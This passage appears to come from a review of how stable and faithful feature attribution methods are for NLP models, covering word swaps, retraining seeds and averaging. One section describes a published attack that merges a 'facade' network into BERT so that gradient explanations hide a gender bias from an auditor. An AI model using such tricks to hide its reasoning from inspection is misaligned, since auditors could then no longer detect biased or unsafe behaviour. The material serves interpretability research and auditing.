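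In all six combinations, the method that differed most from the others in the position of its top token was also the most biased. For token types, this held in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable. However, the result is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even distribution, any method far from it must also be far from them. If most methods shared a bias, the unbiased method would be the outlier.

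Another test used English texts in which a model has to recognize causal statements. Each text contained three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders, so no position had an advantage. Both models were nearly perfect at the task. BERT's top token fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. That may be a property of BERT, since a model given three equally good clues can rely on the last one.

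### Small changes to the text

Swapping a few words for synonyms can reorder the attribution scores without changing the predicted label. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced words with close synonyms of the same part of speech and kept only the versions that left the predicted label unchanged. From these they chose either the version whose IG scores had changed most or a random one. The table gives the rank correlation with the original IG scores on SST-2.

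| Share of words swapped | DistilBERT, worst case | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, worst case | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

These averages are somewhat inflated because Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero. LIME was about as fragile on DistilBERT, at 0.64 in the worst case and 0.79 for random swaps of up to 10 percent, so the problem is not specific to gradient-based methods.

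A model can give two texts the same label and still treat them differently. DistilBERT was 98 percent confident that "a sometimes tedious film" was negative, but only 57 percent confident after three word swaps produced "a occasionally exasperating flick". A faithful attribution should change in a case like this. The RoBERTa results are better evidence of unstable explanations because the model's average confidence stayed at 98 percent however many words changed, though it may still have reached that confidence in different ways.

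*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) defines robustness by how much the attribution changes relative to how noticeably the text changes. Its attack uses a language model to choose substitute words that fit the context. The resulting texts were more fluent than those from earlier attacks and changed the attributions more, so clumsy wording alone can't explain why the scores are fragile.

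Ordinary paraphrases also affect attributions. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that a stability score computed from SHAP values fell by 14 percent for BERT and 10 percent for RoBERTa when paraphrases replaced the SST-2 test sentences. RoBERTa's score was nearly twice BERT's before paraphrasing, so the choice of model affected the score more than paraphrasing did. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.69 under paraphrase for its own method, RISE. Attention and perturbation scores looked more stable but were more sensitive to redundant text in the prompt.

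Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, substituted words in ways that should leave the reason for a prediction intact. For example, they changed "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because", where both "nun" and "woman" support "she" as the next word. They also trained a smaller copy of each model to imitate the original (distillation) and compared each copy's explanations with the original's. The table gives correlations for feminine predictions on the artificial sentences about gender.

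| Method | LSTM, nouns swapped | Transformer, nouns swapped | LSTM, smaller copy | Transformer, smaller copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| IG | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

IG was the most consistent method on the LSTM, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, was the most consistent on the Transformer. A ranking of methods by consistency therefore doesn't carry over between architectures. The comparisons with smaller copies are harder to interpret. The Transformer's copy had 4 layers instead of 16, so it may have to compute the same answers differently.

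Stability under small numerical noise is much easier to achieve. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained models on sensor data to predict how many cycles a jet engine has left before it fails. After they added 5 percent noise to the readings, the new attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original scores, both for IG on an LSTM and for attention weights on a Transformer. Erasing the fifth of the readings that each method scored highest moved the prediction by 36 cycles for IG but only 13 for attention. Because the models differ, this is not a clean comparison of the methods, but stability clearly did not make the attention scores more faithful.

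### New training runs

In the same experiment, IG was much less stable across training runs than under noise. The rank correlation between its attributions for two LSTMs trained with different seeds was 0.63.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of Transformer classifiers that started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the starting values of the layers added on top. Both classifiers in a pair made the same prediction on 88 to 98 percent of texts. For those texts, the researchers took the quarter of tokens with the highest attribution scores from each model and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one.

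They also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same type of pre-trained network but random values in the added layers. A faithful method should give very different scores for these two models. The table averages both comparisons over four Transformers and four datasets.

| Method | Overlap with a retrained model | Overlap with an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 68% | 69% |
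| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Random choices would overlap by about 14 percent. Gradient attributions have the highest overlap in the first column, but they overlap just as much with those from a model that never learned the task. Much of their consistency must therefore come from something the models share, most likely the pre-trained network. Only KernelSHAP, which estimates scores by removing many sets of tokens, gave attributions that were similar across retrained models and substantially different for the model that never learned the task. For the gradient methods, Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the length of a vector, which discards the sign, so signed scores might distinguish the models better.

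Overlap also varies widely between texts, which an average does not show. For one review sentence, the two models' top tokens overlapped by 20 percent. The first model's included "substance" and "coloring", while the second's included "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". For another sentence, the overlap was 100 percent.

*More Than Words* (2021) found that attribution scores were often more stable for sentences than for tokens, though not for every model and dataset. With SHAP scores on IMDB reviews, two equivalent BERT models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases. Sentence scores can be stable even when models differ on which word in the sentence mattered.

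### Unstable explanations or different models

Retrained models can have different attributions because they rely on different words. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the text, such as several words of praise in one review, could partly explain their results.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that models fine-tuned from the same starting point to high accuracy should use comparable features. It therefore treats disagreement between seeds as a sign that the attribution method is unreliable. This assumption is more plausible when only one feature of the input predicts the label well.

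*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* created a task with ten-word sentences in which only the name "John" or "James" determined the class. The paper correlated each model's LRP explanation with the average explanation of the other models. Agreement was nearly perfect, and only the name got a high score. LRP can therefore be very stable across seeds when only one word is informative, so at least some of the disagreement on harder tasks probably reflects real differences between models.

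In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. No word in the second-class texts is evidence for that class, yet the correlation was still about 0.7. If all the models agree equally well with one another, this corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models. The scores tended to be higher at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The models may check those places for a name, but the agreement could equally come from a pattern that LRP produces in all of them.

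On real texts, explanations were more stable for classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics than for separating news from opinion. Distinctive vocabulary probably makes the first task easier to explain, though the two tasks' texts also differed in length and language.

When two models' explanations disagree, testing each explanation on both models can show whether the models or the attribution method caused the disagreement. If deleting the top words in each model's explanation hurts that model more than the other, the models rely on different words. If each explanation predicts both models' behavior equally well or badly, the method more likely caused the disagreement.

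### Hiding a model's reasons from its gradients

Two models can make almost the same predictions but have very different gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) used this in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* to hide what a BERT classifier relies on. They trained a small second network, called a facade, to have large gradients on chosen words while giving every class the same score. They then added its outputs to the original classifier's and merged the two networks' weights into a single larger BERT model.

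A function of one variable shows why this is possible:

g(x) = ε · sin(x/ε²)

With ε = 0.01, g never exceeds 0.01, so adding it to a model hardly changes the output. But its slope reaches 1/ε = 100, which can be much larger than the original model's slope.

In one version, the facade directed the gradient to the first word of the text. On sentiment classification, the merged model's predictions matched the original's 99 percent of the time. The table shows how often the first word got the top score. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients before merging it with the facade.

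| Method | Original model | Merged model | Merged, with small original gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| IG | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

IG resisted the first attack but not the second. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it largely resisted both (5.6 percent in the last column).

Wang and colleagues argue that IG resists the attack because it satisfies implementation invariance. But plain gradients satisfy the same axiom, and the attack succeeded against them almost every time. The axiom also doesn't apply here, because the two models compute slightly different functions. A better explanation is that IG averages the gradients along a path, which cancels rapid ups and downs. With a single input, adding g changes the exact IG score by at most 0.02. With many inputs, only the total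 is bounded this way, so the split among words can still shift, as it did in the second attack.

The attack could mislead an auditor. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The training data had few female surgeons or male physicians, so that the classifier would learn a gender bias. Before the merge, gradient × input scored pronouns such as "she" 15 percent above the average token. After the merge, it scored them 56 percent below average, while IG still scored them well above average.

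In an audit, changing the model is also more realistic than changing the text, because the developer supplies the model and the auditor chooses the inputs. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so this attack doesn't affect them, but other researchers have built attacks on both.

The merged model's gradients are correct as derivatives, since a tiny change to the first word would move the output more than a tiny change elsewhere. They are misleading only if read as showing what would happen if a whole word changed, which is what most users want to know.

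### What averaging gains and hides

Averaging explanations is the obvious way to make them more consistent. If each of m explanations has the same bias b and its own independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/m

If explanations share a bias of b = 0.3 and have independent noise with standard deviation σ = 0.4, averaging 16 of them reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.10, but averaging more can't reduce it below 0.09. Two such averages will also agree closely, so their shared bias can look like a reliable result.

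In Ding and Koehn's experiments on the Transformer, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent method and the best at giving the highest score to a noun of the right gender or number. Nishankar and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 it made attribution maps more stable but not more accurate. The attack by Wang and colleagues fooled SmoothGrad nearly as often as it fooled the plain gradient, because averaging cancels random variation in the gradient but not a gradient that points the same way in every noisy copy.

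Averaging attributions over seeds describes a training procedure instead of a model. If attributions for one classifier assign 0.9 to "superb" and 0.1 to "wonderful", and those for another do the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each word, which is wrong for both classifiers. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) argues that when equally accurate models have different explanations, users need the whole distribution, which in this example would show two kinds of classifier. The paper also found that a simpler model based on textual features always converged to the same solution and so had identical explanations, though it was slightly less accurate.

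*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) instead averaged the model's weights during training, which made the resulting models less sensitive to the seed. This avoids the mismatch because the explanation then describes the model that people use.

Averaging over methods is the hardest to justify. The average counts similar methods, such as IG and Grad-SHAP, separately even though they share most of their errors. Dissimilar methods may measure different things. For example, if either of two words is enough to raise a score by 1, LOO gives both words 0 and IG might give each 0.5. The average, 0.25, is neither the effect of deleting one word nor that word's share of the increase.
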